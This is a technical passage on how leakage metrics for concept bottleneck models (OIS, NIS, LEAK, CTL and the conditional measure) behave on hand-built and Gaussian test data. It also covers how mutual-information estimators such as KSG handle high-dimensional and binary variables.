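- A linear regression, as in SAP, predicts mostly from the large jump between 0.05 and 0.95. The position inside a range shifts the prediction very little, so the second-best learned concept still looks like a poor predictor.
- R⁴ also asks how well the true concept predicts the learned one. Concept 2 can move the score of concept 1 only within a range 0.05 wide, so it explains almost none of that score's variation.
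- DCI trains a predictor on all five scores together. The predictor can read concept 2 easily from the score for concept 2, and has no reason to decode it from the score for concept 1. The extra copies go unused and hardly affect the result.

The table's MIG of 99.93% for the pure set does not fit the description of the data. Two labels that agree 58% of the time share about 0.019 bits, so the MIG should be about 98%. Independent concepts would give 99.93%, but the NIS values fit correlated ones. The disentanglement scores may come from a version of the data without the covariance. Even then, MIG would miss the impurity, since the bins hide the sub-intervals in both versions.

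### How much of the leak OIS recovered

The construction is fully specified, so we can calculate what OIS should have been. The figures in the rest of this part are our own calculations.

OIS compares how well each learned concept predicts each label with how well the true concepts do. In the impure set, a perfect probe would predict every label from every score, so all 25 entries of the purity matrix would be 1. In the oracle matrix, the five diagonal entries are also 1, because a label predicts itself. The 20 off-diagonal entries are 0.58, because that is the AUC when one label predicts another that agrees with it 58% of the time. So 20 entries differ by 0.42, and

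OIS = (2/5) × √(20 × 0.42²) ≈ 0.75

The measured value of 22.58% is 30% of that. If the shortfall was spread evenly, the typical probe reached an AUC of about 0.71 out of a possible 1.

A leak-free set should score 0, but the pure set scored 4.69%, which corresponds to a typical difference of 0.026 in each off-diagonal AUC. The metric's usual 80/20 split leaves 600 samples for scoring, which gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.02. The 4.69% is therefore probably sampling noise. OIS squares the differences, so this noise does not cancel out. The usable range of OIS on this dataset is about 5% to 75%, so reading either score on a scale from 0 to 100% would be misleading.

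The probe is the likely cause of the shortfall. Its 32 hidden units receive a single number as input. To recover the concept encoded in the last binary digit, its output has to switch between "present" and "absent" from each sub-interval to the next, 15 times within a range 0.05 wide. Training makes 25 passes through 2,400 samples in batches of 128, or about 475 updates, which is very few for learning such a jagged function.

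The probe may not have decoded the sub-intervals. The first digit of the binary number puts the score in the upper half of its range if the first of the other concepts is present. A higher score within a range is therefore evidence that this concept is present, and weaker evidence for the concepts encoded in the later digits. Ranking the samples by their raw score, without a probe, gives AUCs of 0.82, 0.74, 0.69 and 0.67 for the four other concepts. The resulting OIS is about 29%, higher than the 22.58% that the trained probes achieved.

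So the experiment shows that OIS responds to a very large leak, but not that the probe can decode a complicated encoding. A harder version would assign the 16 combinations to the sub-intervals in random order. The scores would still leak 3.85 bits, but a higher score would no longer indicate any particular concept, so a probe that had learned only the general trend would detect little of the leak.

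Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran the earlier check on probe size, in which OIS levelled off from 32 hidden units, on networks trained on dSprites and not on the hand-built scores, so it doesn't help here. A plateau there could mean that 32 units recover everything, or that somewhat larger probes miss the same things. Because the correct answer is known for the hand-built scores, an evaluator could use them to find out, by enlarging the probe or training it for longer until OIS approached 75%.

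The test covers only two levels of leakage, none and all, so it doesn't show whether OIS would rise steadily if a score revealed one other concept, then two, then three.

### Why NIS does not start at 50%

NIS removes the learned concepts that correlate with a label and scores how well the rest predict that label, without subtracting a baseline. The pure set scored 66.25% even though it had no leakage, and most of the excess over 50% comes from correlations among the true concepts.

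Labels that agree 58% of the time have a correlation of 0.16. For thresholds below that, the niche of concept 1 contains all five learned concepts, so nothing is left to predict from and the AUC is 0.5. For thresholds from 0.2 to 0.95, the niche contains only the unit for concept 1. The other four units remain, and because each is weakly correlated with concept 1, together they predict it with an AUC of up to 0.65. At a threshold of 1, no correlation exceeds the threshold, so the niche is empty, the unit for concept 1 also remains, and the AUC is 1. Averaging over the thresholds gives an NIS of about 63%, just below the reported range of 66.25 ± 2.31%.

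The same calculation gives a ceiling for the impure set. Any one of the four remaining scores now determines concept 1, so the AUC is 1 at thresholds of 0.2 and above, and NIS should be about 91%. The measured NIS was 72.36%, a rise of 6 points out of a possible 28.

An NIS value needs a baseline from the same dataset, which an evaluator can get by computing NIS on the true labels instead of the learned concepts. On this dataset, that baseline would show that a model with no leakage scores well above 50%.

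### How later papers use the two scores

Researchers soon used OIS as a standard for judging other metrics. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, proposed several measures of whether a model represents related concepts in similar ways. One of them, robustness, measures whether those similarities survive small changes to the data. On most of their datasets, the method with the higher robustness also had the lower OIS, which Raman and colleagues took as a sign that their measures capture something fundamental about the representations. This argument depends on OIS being a reliable metric, and they compared only two methods.

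Papers still reported both scores in 2026. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* uses them as its main evidence that its training penalty reduces leakage on the image datasets CUB, AwA2 and aPY. For a soft, jointly trained CBM on CUB, it reports that the penalty lowers OIS from 4.69% to 2.01% and NIS from 66.25% to 62.32%. The paper describes an NIS of 0.5 as "no impurity", but the hand-built pure set, which has no impurity, scored 66.25%. Concepts in CUB are also highly correlated, so an NIS in the sixties does not by itself indicate a leak.

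The starting values in that comparison, an OIS of 4.69 ± 0.43 and an NIS of 66.25 ± 2.31, are identical, down to the margins of error, to those of the pure set from 2023. A coincidence is very unlikely, because the 2023 values describe five invented concepts and the later ones describe a network trained on photographs with 112 concepts. A copying error is one possible explanation. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* also gives the same leakage figures on CUB as on AwA2 for each of two other unpenalised models, AR-CBM and ProbCBM. The reductions it reports relative to these baselines need checking before anyone relies on them.

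Parveen and Zia (2026), in *Certified, Not Explained*, examined what OIS measures in trained CBMs. Their models predict from CT scans whether a lung nodule is malignant, using six concepts rated by radiologists, such as how spiky the nodule's outline is. They used the same kind of 32-unit probe and separated the diagonal of the matrix from the rest. Between 54% and 60% of the squared OIS came from the diagonal, which reflects how poorly a concept's own features predict it. In the hand-built data this part is zero, because every score identifies its own concept perfectly. The 2023 test therefore left out the larger component of OIS in these models.

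The difference affected comparisons between models. Parveen and Zia changed one design so that each concept was read from its own separate group of features. This lowered the average cross-concept AUC, measured relative to the oracle, by 0.024, and did so in all five cross-validation folds. OIS did not reflect the improvement; it was 0.349 with the separation and 0.347 without it. In another pair of models, OIS was higher for the one with less cross-concept information. That model also predicted its own concepts less well, and once Parveen and Zia corrected for this, the difference in cross-concept information was no longer consistent across folds.

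Other recent work, by Skirzyński and colleagues and in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, reports CTL and ICL, the scores based on mutual information. The hand-built scores would be a useful check on ICL as well, since its value depends on the choice of bins, the same choice that made MIG fail. With bins 0.05 wide, the impure set has an ICL of 0, the same as if nothing had leaked. With bins that match the sub-intervals, any two scores share all 4.85 bits, and ICL is above 0.99.

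## Gaussian data with an adjustable leak, and distributions with known mutual information

To test their conditional measure, the information that ĉ gives about y once c is known, Makonnen and colleagues needed a task label and more levels of leakage than the two in the hand-built scores, so they wrote a generator that provides both. Their estimates correctly fell as the leak shrank. But the researchers did not calculate how large the leak was at any setting, so the result is evidence that the estimates move in the right direction but little evidence that their size is right. Checking the size requires distributions whose mutual information is known exactly, and researchers who study mutual-information estimators have built dozens of them.

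### How the generator builds a leak

The program creates each example in four steps:

1. It draws d numbers, the features x, from a joint normal distribution.
2. It mixes the first b features with random weights, written as a matrix A, to get one number per concept. It adds noise, converts the result to a probability with the sigmoid function σ, and flips a coin with that probability. The outcome is the concept label c.
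3. It mixes the other d − b features with a second set of random weights, B. This mixture, Bx, is the leak. The "learned" concept is ĉ = σ(Ax + Bx + noise), so no model learns anything here.
4. It feeds c and Bx into a small network with fixed random weights, which outputs probabilities for five classes, and draws the task label y from them.

With d = 500 and b = 100, for example, the first 100 features determine the concepts and the other 400 form the leak. Raising b to 400 leaves only 100 features for the leak. The generator can also exclude some features from both mixtures for finer control, but Makonnen and colleagues left that setting at zero.

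The calculations of the leak's relative size here and below are this report's own. They assume independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, because the paper does not specify the mean or covariance. Each component of Bx is a sum of d − b features with random weights, so its variance is about d − b. Bx always has k components, where k is the number of concepts. Raising b therefore makes every component of the leak smaller without removing any, and it makes the concept signal Ax, which hides the leak inside ĉ, larger.

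The task label also depends far more on the leak than on the concepts. Each hidden unit of the small network adds up k concept labels and k leak components, with weights from the same distribution. A concept label is 0 or 1, so its variance is at most 0.25, while a leak component has a variance of at least 50 in every setting tested. The leak therefore causes at least 200 times as much variation in these sums as the concept labels do. Makonnen and colleagues intended the true concepts to be informative about the target, but under these assumptions the concepts say hardly anything about it, and H(y | c) is close to H(y). The problem was milder in the animal classifier, where fur and tail at least identified the frogs.

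### Settings, and entropies from classifiers

Makonnen and colleagues varied the number of examples n (500, 2,000 or 10,000), the number of features d (500 or 2,500), the number of concepts k (50 or 200) and the noise variance (0.5 or 2). For each of the 24 combinations, they tried 30 values of b between k and d − k and averaged the estimated leakage over five runs.

They also compared three kinds of classifier for estimating the two entropies: a neural network with a single hidden layer; a random forest, which averages many separately fitted decision trees; and XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of the trees before it. All three used their default settings unless stated otherwise.

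An entropy estimate needs good probabilities, but a classifier that usually picks the right class can still be far too confident. Makonnen and colleagues corrected for this with temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw outputs by one number, normally chosen to give the best probabilities on validation data. The most likely class stays the same, but a prediction of 0.99 might become 0.8.

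Calibration reduces the classifiers' errors but does not eliminate them. Errors in estimating H(y | c) raise the leakage estimate and errors in estimating H(y | ĉ, c) lower it, but the two are unlikely to cancel. The true concepts carry almost no information about y in this data, so a classifier given only c can do nearly as well as possible by predicting the class frequencies. The classifier given both ĉ and c has twice as many inputs, and it has to learn the behaviour of a random network from noisy versions of that network's inputs. Its error will usually be larger, which pulls the estimate below the true value. The estimate is about 0 if this classifier learns nothing from ĉ, and negative if it overfits.

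Small samples add random error. Makonnen and colleagues used 70% of each dataset for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, so a dataset of 500 examples has 350 for training and 75 for testing. If the loss has a standard deviation of about 1 bit across examples, its average over 75 examples has a standard error of 0.12 bits.

### What the estimates did

Estimated leakage fell as b rose in nearly all configurations. The trend was clearer with more examples and with less noise.

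XGBoost was the most reliable of the three classifiers. Its estimates fell consistently and were rarely negative, though they fluctuated somewhat with high noise and many concepts. The neural network did reasonably well at low noise but became erratic at high noise. The random forest's estimates were generally small, often negative, and hardly changed with b. A developer using only the random forest might have concluded that the leak was negligible at every setting.

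The distribution of the scores may explain part of this ranking. With 500 features, the input to the sigmoid has a standard deviation of about 22, so around 84% of the learned concepts are below 0.01 or above 0.99. Much of the leak is then in differences such as that between 0.00001 and 0.00000001, which are effectively the same input to a neural network. A decision tree can separate them because it only compares each score with a threshold. The random forest has this advantage too, but Makonnen and colleagues attribute its weaker results to poor probability estimates and a tendency to overfit.

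They report that all the negative estimates occur in "the smallest dataset setting (d=500)". In their notation, d is the number of features and n is the number of examples, but the smallest value of both is 500, so it is unclear which they mean. They attribute the negative values partly to the small number of runs. More runs would average out random errors, but a classifier that overfits every time would still give a negative average.

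The estimates also followed the expected trend more closely with 2,500 features than with 500. With 500 features, they did better when there were fewer concepts. Makonnen and colleagues suggest that higher-dimensional spaces make the measure more stable. There is a simpler possible explanation, because b has to stay between k and d − k, and this restricts how much the leak can vary:

| Features (d) | Concepts (k) | Range of b | Leak's share of the variance inside ĉ |
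|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 50 to 450 | 90% to 10% |
| 500 | 200 | 200 to 300 | 60% to 40% |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 to 2,450 | 98% to 2% |
| 2,500 | 200 | 200 to 2,300 | 92% to 8% |

With 500 features and 200 concepts, all 30 leakage levels fall between 40% and 60%. Even a correct metric would show only a shallow slope over that range, and noise could easily hide it. Poor results in that setting may be due more to the test's narrow range than to the metric.

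Estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200. Makonnen and colleagues suggest that a smaller bottleneck increases the potential for leakage. But for a given b and d, the leak makes up the same share of each score regardless of the number of concepts. The classifier has 100 inputs with 50 concepts and 400 with 200, so it may recover less of the same leak with 200. The trend test can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows the true values for either number of concepts.

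### Why the right trend is not enough

A reduced version of the generator shows what is missing. Keep one concept and remove the noise. Let the concept be present when Ax is positive, and let the task label be 1 when the leak Bx is positive. Since the leak almost entirely determines the label in the full generator, this is a reasonable miniature of it. The conditional measure now has an exact value, which depends only on the ratio of b to d:

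| b (out of 500) | ĉ agrees with c after rounding | True leakage (bits) | Leakage left after rounding ĉ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 250 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 400 | 85% | 0.27 | 0.17 |

An estimator that returned 0.07, 0.05 and 0.03 bits would underestimate the leak by nine tenths, but it would still do well on the published test because its estimates fall as b rises.

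One can also compute true values for the full generator, although this takes more work. The generator defines the probability of every class for a given c and Bx. For each test example, one could sample many leaks consistent with the observed c and ĉ, average the class probabilities over them, and compute the entropy without training a classifier. Comparing XGBoost's estimates with those values would show how much of the leak it recovers and whether that fraction changes with k.

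The agreement column shows a different problem. Rounding ĉ gives the sign of Ax + Bx, while c nearly always follows the sign of Ax alone. The signs of two normal variables with correlation r agree with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Here r is √(b/d), which is 0.45 for b = 100 and 0.89 for b = 400, so the signs agree in 65% and 85% of cases. The coin flips and noise of the full generator change these figures by less than one percentage point.

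A CBM whose concepts are wrong in a third of cases would be useless in practice, and leakage does not require such errors. The animal classifier leaked with perfect concept accuracy, and rounding removed that leak completely. In the miniature, 60 to 70% of the leak remains after rounding, because it is large enough to push scores across 0.5. Most of the leakage the generator creates therefore comes through wrong concepts, which provides little evidence about the subtler kind carried by small differences between scores, such as 0.97 and 0.99.

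As b rises, concept errors fall along with the leak, from 35% to 15% in the table. A metric that measured only concept errors would therefore show the same downward trend. OIS, for instance, counts poorly predicted concepts as impurity, so it might fall here even if it detected no leak. The conditional measure is unaffected by random errors by definition, but this experiment doesn't demonstrate that.

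Shrinking the leak alone does not solve the problem. With b = 250, multiplying Bx by 0.05 would move fewer than 2% of scores across 0.5, but Ax varies continuously over a much wider range than the reduced leak and would hide it almost completely. A better generator would give every present concept the same base score, or nearly the same as in the hand-built data, and add the leak to it. Concept accuracy could then stay at 100% while the leak varied from zero to its maximum.

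### The same measure on trained CBMs

Makonnen and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment in which a real model produced the learned concepts. They generated 10,000 examples with 1,000 features and b = 160, which leaves 840 features for the leak, and trained soft CBMs jointly on them. They repeated this with different numbers of concepts and values of λ, the weight of the concept loss. A small λ rewards leakage, so the estimates should fall as λ rises, and they did for every number of concepts.

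This is induced leakage, and it is more realistic than the constructed scores. A model can predict these concepts with up to about 96% accuracy, the limit set by the coin flips in the generator. So the experiment can include models that leak while predicting concepts accurately, which the constructed ĉ never does. The estimates were lower than for the constructed scores, which could mean that trained models leak less here or that their leaks are harder for the classifier to find.

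In this data, the true concepts barely help with the task, so nearly all of a model's accuracy beyond guessing the most common class must come from leakage. Task accuracy therefore gives a lower bound on the number of leaked bits, just as 69% accuracy implied at least 0.11 bits in the digit experiment. This bound would allow an independent check of the estimator, because an estimate below it would mean the estimator had missed part of the leak.

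### Building distributions with an exact answer

Researchers who study mutual-information estimators call tests like the one with b consistency tests. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) describes these tests, in which researchers corrupt data step by step and check that the estimates don't rise. They work on realistic data but don't provide the true mutual information. The alternative is to start from a distribution whose mutual information can be calculated with a formula.

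The usual starting point is a pair of normal variables with correlation ρ, whose mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). A correlation of 0.75 gives 0.41 nats, or 0.60 bits. Such data are easy for estimators because the mutual information depends only on the correlation.

*Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) makes the problem harder without losing the exact answer. Mutual information does not change when a continuous function transforms one of the variables, as long as no two inputs give the same output. One can therefore stretch the tails of both variables, squeeze them into the range from 0 to 1, give them several peaks, or roll one of them up into a spiral in a higher-dimensional space. Each of these transformations makes the data look very different but leaves the mutual information at 0.41 nats.

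Czyż and colleagues built forty tasks in this way, with 1 to 25 dimensions per variable and true mutual information of up to 2 nats, and ran nine estimators on samples of 10,000 points. Most estimators did well on one-dimensional and normal data, but did worse on long-tailed distributions, strong transformations, and data in which only a few of many dimensions carry the information. They concluded that the usual tests on normal data had made estimators look better than they are.

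The sigmoid preserves mutual information, so a CBM's logits and probabilities contain the same leak. But Czyż and colleagues found that estimates often change under transformations that preserve mutual information, even with large samples. A leakage score can therefore differ between logits and probabilities for the same model. Computing the score on both would be an easy way to check the estimator, since any difference must be estimation error.

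### How the KSG estimator works

Researchers have estimated CTL and ICL for continuous concept scores with nearest-neighbour methods. The best known is KSG, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger and introduced in *Estimating Mutual Information*. It uses no bins and needs no training.

Suppose the data consists of N pairs (x, y), where both values are numbers. For each pair, KSG finds the m-th nearest neighbour, counting the distance between two pairs as the larger of the difference in x and the difference in y. It then looks at each variable separately and counts how many points are closer than that distance in x alone, nₓ, and in y alone, nᵧ. The estimate is

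I = ψ(m) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(nᵧ + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

The estimator detects dependence through the counts. With 10,000 points and m = 3, two independent, evenly spread variables give a typical count of about 158 on each axis. Many points are close in x, but most of them are far apart in y. The formula then gives 9.21 + 0.92 − 10.13 = 0. If x and y are dependent, points that are close in x tend to be close in y too, so the third neighbour is nearer and the counts are smaller. If the count falls to 100 on each axis, the estimate rises to 0.91 nats, or 1.3 bits.

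KSG has finer resolution where points are dense, because neighbours are closer together there. According to Kraskov and colleagues, its estimate is zero for independent variables, apart from random fluctuations.

This adaptive resolution should let KSG detect the leak in the hand-built impure scores, which MIG's bins were too wide to detect. On a plot of one score against another, each combination of labels has its own tiny square with about 94 samples, so a point's three nearest neighbours nearly always lie in the same square. By the formula, KSG's estimate should be close to the correct 4.85 bits for any two impure scores.

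### Many dimensions

A concept embedding model passes a vector for each concept, and KSG can fail on vectors. Czyż and colleagues tested it on pairs of vectors, x and y, in which two dimensions of x each had a correlation of 0.8 with a different dimension of y, and all other dimensions were noise. The true mutual information is 1.02 nats. KSG recovered about 70% of it with 5 dimensions per vector and about 10% with 25.

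The noise dimensions cause this because the distance between two points depends on all dimensions, so points that match in the two relevant ones are usually still far apart in the others. The nearest neighbours are then nearly random in the relevant dimensions, and the counts are similar to those for independent variables. Neural estimators, which train a network to tell true pairs (x, y) from shuffled ones, performed steadily on the same tasks.

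KSG can be accurate on high-dimensional data if the data is first reduced to a few dimensions. Foresti and colleagues tested estimators on pairs of photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of object. They chose the class of each photograph so that the two classes in a pair shared a known amount of information. This is also the mutual information of the photographs, provided that each one reveals its class and the two have nothing else in common. They then used a neural network to reduce each photograph to a vector of 16 numbers. KSG was off by at most 0.01 nats for true values between 0 and 2.3 nats. With vectors of 512 numbers, it did not finish within the time limit.

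Geometry probably explains the difference between the two results. A network trained to recognise objects places photographs of the same class close together, so nearest neighbours share a class. In the data of Czyż and colleagues, the informative dimensions contributed little to the distance between points. A leak in a concept vector could resemble either case. If most of the vector describes irrelevant details of the image and only a few dimensions reveal another concept, KSG's estimate will be far too low.

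Parisini and colleagues report that CEMs have both interconcept and concepts-task leakage. If an estimator gives values that are too low for vectors, this finding is more convincing, because the true leak is probably larger. A low score for a CEM would then be weak evidence that it doesn't leak. A ranking that puts a CEM below a soft CBM is also doubtful if the CEM's score comes from vectors and the soft CBM's from single numbers.

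### Binary and mixed variables

KSG assumes continuous variables, but concept labels, task labels and the outputs of a hard CBM are discrete. If both variables are binary, thousands of points have identical values and the distance to the third neighbour is 0. No point can be closer than that, so both counts are 0. With 10,000 points, the formula then returns 11.3 nats for any two binary variables, even independent ones. Their true mutual information can't exceed 0.69 nats.

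Adding a tiny random number to every value breaks the ties. Each point's nearest neighbours then share its pair of binary values, and the formula gives about 0 for two independent fair coins and about 0.69 nats for two that always match. For binary variables, though, it is easier to count how often each combination occurs and apply the definition of mutual information directly.

CTL usually needs a mixed estimate, because I(ĉᵢ; y) relates a continuous score to a discrete label. Foresti and colleagues included such a case, in which y is a rounded version of a normal variable x. KSG had a larger average error on this data than on ordinary normal data at every value of m they tried, from 1 to 20. With m = 3, the errors were 2.79 and 2.12 nats. These averages cover true values of up to 10 nats, so errors on a leak of half a bit would be much smaller. KSG was most accurate with m = 1 on both kinds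 of data.

WKL, another nearest-neighbour estimator, was less accurate. On the rounded data, its average error was close to 5 nats, about the error from always returning 0 when the true values are spread evenly from 0 to 10. On the 16-number photograph vectors, its error equalled the true value in every case, so it returned 0 each time. A leakage score based on WKL could therefore make every model appear free of leakage.

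The subtraction in CTL makes these errors more serious, because a modest error in mutual information can hide a small leak. Suppose a learned concept shares 1.00 bits with the task label, and its concept label shares 0.95 bits. The leak is 0.05 bits. If the estimator is 10% too low on the continuous score, it returns 0.90 bits. The value for the concept label comes from simple counting and is nearly exact, so the errors don't cancel. The difference is −0.05 bits, which CTL sets to 0, so it misses the leak.

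### Choosing an estimator, and a test with a known leak

Foresti and colleagues found that no estimator was best in every case. Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate for low-dimensional data and needed the least computation. Neural estimators worked in many dimensions but tended to saturate when the true value was high. Leakage benchmarks seldom reach such high values, since a label with five classes has at most 1.6 nats of entropy. But the neural estimators also did poorly on raw images at moderate values. On pairs of handwritten digits that shared 2.3 nats, one was off by 1.36 nats. They were nearly exact on the CIFAR-10 photographs after a separate network compressed the images, so Foresti and colleagues recommend compression even for neural methods.

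None of this directly validates a leakage metric. The conditional measure, CTL and ICL all depend on a difference between two quantities, while these benchmarks test estimates of a single quantity. The classifiers that Makonnen and colleagues used also differ from the neural estimators in the benchmarks. The classifiers predict y directly, while the estimators separate true pairs from shuffled ones, so an accuracy figure for one method doesn't apply to the other.

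The construction behind the benchmarks does carry over. Let the concept label c be a fair coin, let z be a second, independent coin, and let the task label y equal z in 90% of cases. A unit that encodes both c and z leaks 0.53 bits about y. The conditional measure and the unit's CTL should both equal this value, since c is independent of y and y has 1 bit of entropy. Any transformation that keeps c and z recoverable leaves both values unchanged, so the unit can be a single score with perfect concept accuracy or a tangled vector of 16 numbers. Foresti and colleagues show how to train networks that perform such transformations, and every estimator they tested did much worse on the transformed data than on the original Gaussian data. A leakage metric that still gave 0.53 bits after such a transformation would have passed a test of amount as well as direction.

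## Concepts that are irrelevant to the task by construction

Estimating leakage in bits is difficult even on Gaussian data. An older test avoids this problem by using only concepts that are irrelevant to the task. Because the true concept labels carry no information about the task label, predictions based on them alone can't beat chance, so any accuracy the model achieves above chance must come from leakage. Researchers have used this test since 2021, and two metrics from 2025 build on the idea.

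### Missing digits and four clusters

Mahinpei and colleagues ran the first of these tests on a set of handwritten digits that contained no fours or fives. The head predicted parity (odd or even) from "is a four" and "is a five" scores, which also contained a rough description of the image. They found the direction along which the images vary most (the first principal component). An image's position along it predicts parity with 86% accuracy. That position had a correlation of −0.72 with the "is a four" scores and −0.67 with the "is a five" scores.

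Lockhart and colleagues built smaller datasets in which the leak is visible on a plot. Their Blobs data consists of four clusters of points in a plane:

| Cluster centre | Concept | Task label | Position relative to a boundary at height 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | absent | 0 | far below |
| (1, −1) | absent | 1 | just below |
| (1, 1) | present | 0 | just above |
| (−1, 2) | present | 1 | far above |

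Each concept value occurs equally often with both task labels, so the concept doesn't help predict the task label. But a soft score rises with height. If the network learns a horizontal boundary, the clusters might score 0.02, 0.12, 0.88 and 0.98 from bottom to top, and a head can assign a task label to each score. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes this information about the task.

In a second dataset, NoConceptBlobs, the concept is absent everywhere, as in the digit experiment. The network puts its boundary above all the points, but the points' distances from the boundary still separate the task labels.

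Lockhart and colleagues used a 3-nearest-neighbour classifier as the head, which takes a majority vote among the three training examples with the closest scores. It isn't trained by gradient descent, so a failure to converge can't hide a leak.

| Experiment | Accuracy without leakage | Accuracy with soft scores | Minimum leak (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Mahinpei and colleagues | 50% (expected) | 69% | 0.11 |
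| Digits, Lockhart and colleagues | 50.5% (rounded scores) | 67.3% | 0.09 |
| Blobs | 49.5% (rounded scores) | 85.6% | 0.41 |
| NoConceptBlobs | 47.4% (rounded scores) | 98.1% | 0.86 |

The last column applies the inequality used earlier for the digit experiment, which gives only a lower bound.

Accuracy on Blobs ranged from 64% to 96% over 20 repeats. The angle of the learned boundary may explain part of this spread. A soft score leaks information about the task only when the task label varies with distance from the concept boundary. If the boundary drops half a unit for every unit to the right, both upper clusters lie at the same distance from it, and half the leak disappears. An experimenter could therefore adjust the leak in a trained model by moving the clusters up or down, starting from equal heights, where a horizontal boundary leaks nothing.

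### The baseline has to be measured

Concepts that seem irrelevant can still help with the task. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and invented meaningless concepts, each true if a weighted sum of the pixels fell below a random threshold. The task was again to predict parity, and guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from binary values | Accuracy from soft scores | Difference (points) |
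|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 |

With 100 concepts, an evaluator who assumed a baseline of 50% would count 42 points as leakage instead of 14. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that even hard concepts can carry more information than intended. Another, simpler reason is probably that these "random" concepts were relevant to parity. The random weights were all between 0 and 1, so each sum mostly measures how much ink the digit contains, and zeros and sixes usually contain more ink than ones and sevens.

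Lockhart and colleagues also ran the digit task with all ten digits present. A model that recognises only one odd and one even digit classifies a fifth of the images correctly and gets half of the rest right by chance, which gives 60% accuracy. Accuracy was 59.6% with rounded scores and 64.2% with soft scores. This gap of 4.6 points compares with 16.8 when the two digits were missing.

The excess also depends on the model's output function. Mahinpei and colleagues made a dataset with two features and three mutually exclusive concepts, whose true values predict the task with 74.5% accuracy. Learned concepts reached 95.9% when the outputs were unbounded and 89.5% when a sigmoid limited them to between 0 and 1. Mahinpei and colleagues attribute the drop to a harder optimisation problem for the head. If so, the test measures how much information a particular head can extract from the scores,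 which may be less than they contain.

Some of the excess can come from legitimate uncertainty about the concept. In OverlappingBlobs, another dataset by Lockhart and colleagues, the concept is impossible to determine for every point with task label 0, so uncertainty about the concept predicts the task label well. Rounded scores gave 51.9% accuracy and soft scores 99.7%.

To separate uncertainty from other information, Lockhart and colleagues used Monte-Carlo dropout, switching off random neurons at prediction time and averaging many rounded predictions. This reached 95.2% on OverlappingBlobs but only 49.7% on Blobs, so most of the excess on OverlappingBlobs can come from uncertainty alone. Uncertainty still counts as leakage if leakage is defined as "information beyond the concept label", but few users would want to remove it.

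On real data, the baseline also depends on which labels count as true. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the concept annotations of individual bird photographs. The best one identified species with 37.5% accuracy, while widely used concept models have reported accuracies above 70%. With majority-vote labels, however, each species has a unique list of concepts, so a lookup table could identify every bird and none of a model's accuracy would count as excess. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37% as a reference point rather than a strict limit, because the annotations are noisy and a model may detect gradations that a yes-or-no label omits.

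### The LEAK score

Marconato and colleagues also used irrelevant concepts in their 2022 work on GlanceNets, a variant of the CBM. They compared a predictor trained on irrelevant learned concepts with a random one. This requires someone to know which concepts are irrelevant, and for most datasets nobody does. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, replaced that knowledge with a ranking. Their score, LEAK, takes four steps for a model with k concepts:

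1. Sort the concepts by the correlation of their true labels with the task label, least correlated first.
2. Take the first ℓ concepts. Train one linear classifier (a support vector machine, or SVM) to predict the task label from their true values and another to predict it from their learned values.
3. Subtract the F1 score of the first classifier from that of the second to get gapℓ. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of positive cases found).
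4. Repeat for every ℓ from 1 to k, set negative gaps to 0, average them, and divide by Z, which is 1 minus the average F1 of the true concepts.

In symbols,

LEAK = (1 / kZ) Σ max(gapℓ, 0)

Dividing by Z makes the maximum 1. Suppose the task label y is 0 or 1 with equal probability and there are three binary concepts. The first is unrelated to y, the second matches y in 75% of cases, and the third always matches it. The model predicts the second and third concepts perfectly, but its first unit does not depend on the first concept and matches y in 90% of cases. If errors are equally common in both directions, F1 equals accuracy, and a random classifier scores 0.5.

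| Concepts used | F1 from true concepts | F1 from learned concepts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| First two | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| All three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The average gap is 0.183 and Z is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so LEAK is 0.73. The conditional leakage measure would be 0 here because the three true concepts together determine y.

The score depends heavily on which unit leaks. If the second unit carries the 90% signal and the first works correctly, only the middle gap remains and LEAK falls to 0.20. The order of the concepts therefore matters, and correlation is an awkward way to choose it. A correlation of −0.9 is as informative as one of +0.9, so the evaluator has to sort by absolute value. With 200 bird species, the correlation also depends on how the species are numbered, unless the evaluator computes it separately for each species.

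A linear classifier can also miss much of a leak. Suppose the first unit predicts its own concept correctly and encodes y in small differences, with scores of 0.01 and 0.97 when y is 0, and 0.03 and 0.99 when y is 1. The score determines y completely, but a linear classifier with a single input can apply only one threshold, so its accuracy is at most 75%. The scores on Blobs alternate in the same way. Debole and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a linear layer may fail to extract information that one concept contains about another, which would give a LEAK of 0.

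### How LEAK did on simulated concepts

The journal version, by Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), adds a check with planted leakage. They drew 16 independent concepts, each uniform between −1 and 1, and computed a binary task label from a random linear combination of the first four. They then wrote four kinds of "learned" concepts for 10,000 examples:

| Learned concepts | Setting | LEAK |
|---|---|---|
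| Random numbers | – | 0.021 |
| True concepts plus noise | noise variance 0.1 to 1 | 0.001 |
| Task label (−1 or 1) plus noise in all 16 units | noise variance 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.96, 0.78, 0.67, 0.58 |
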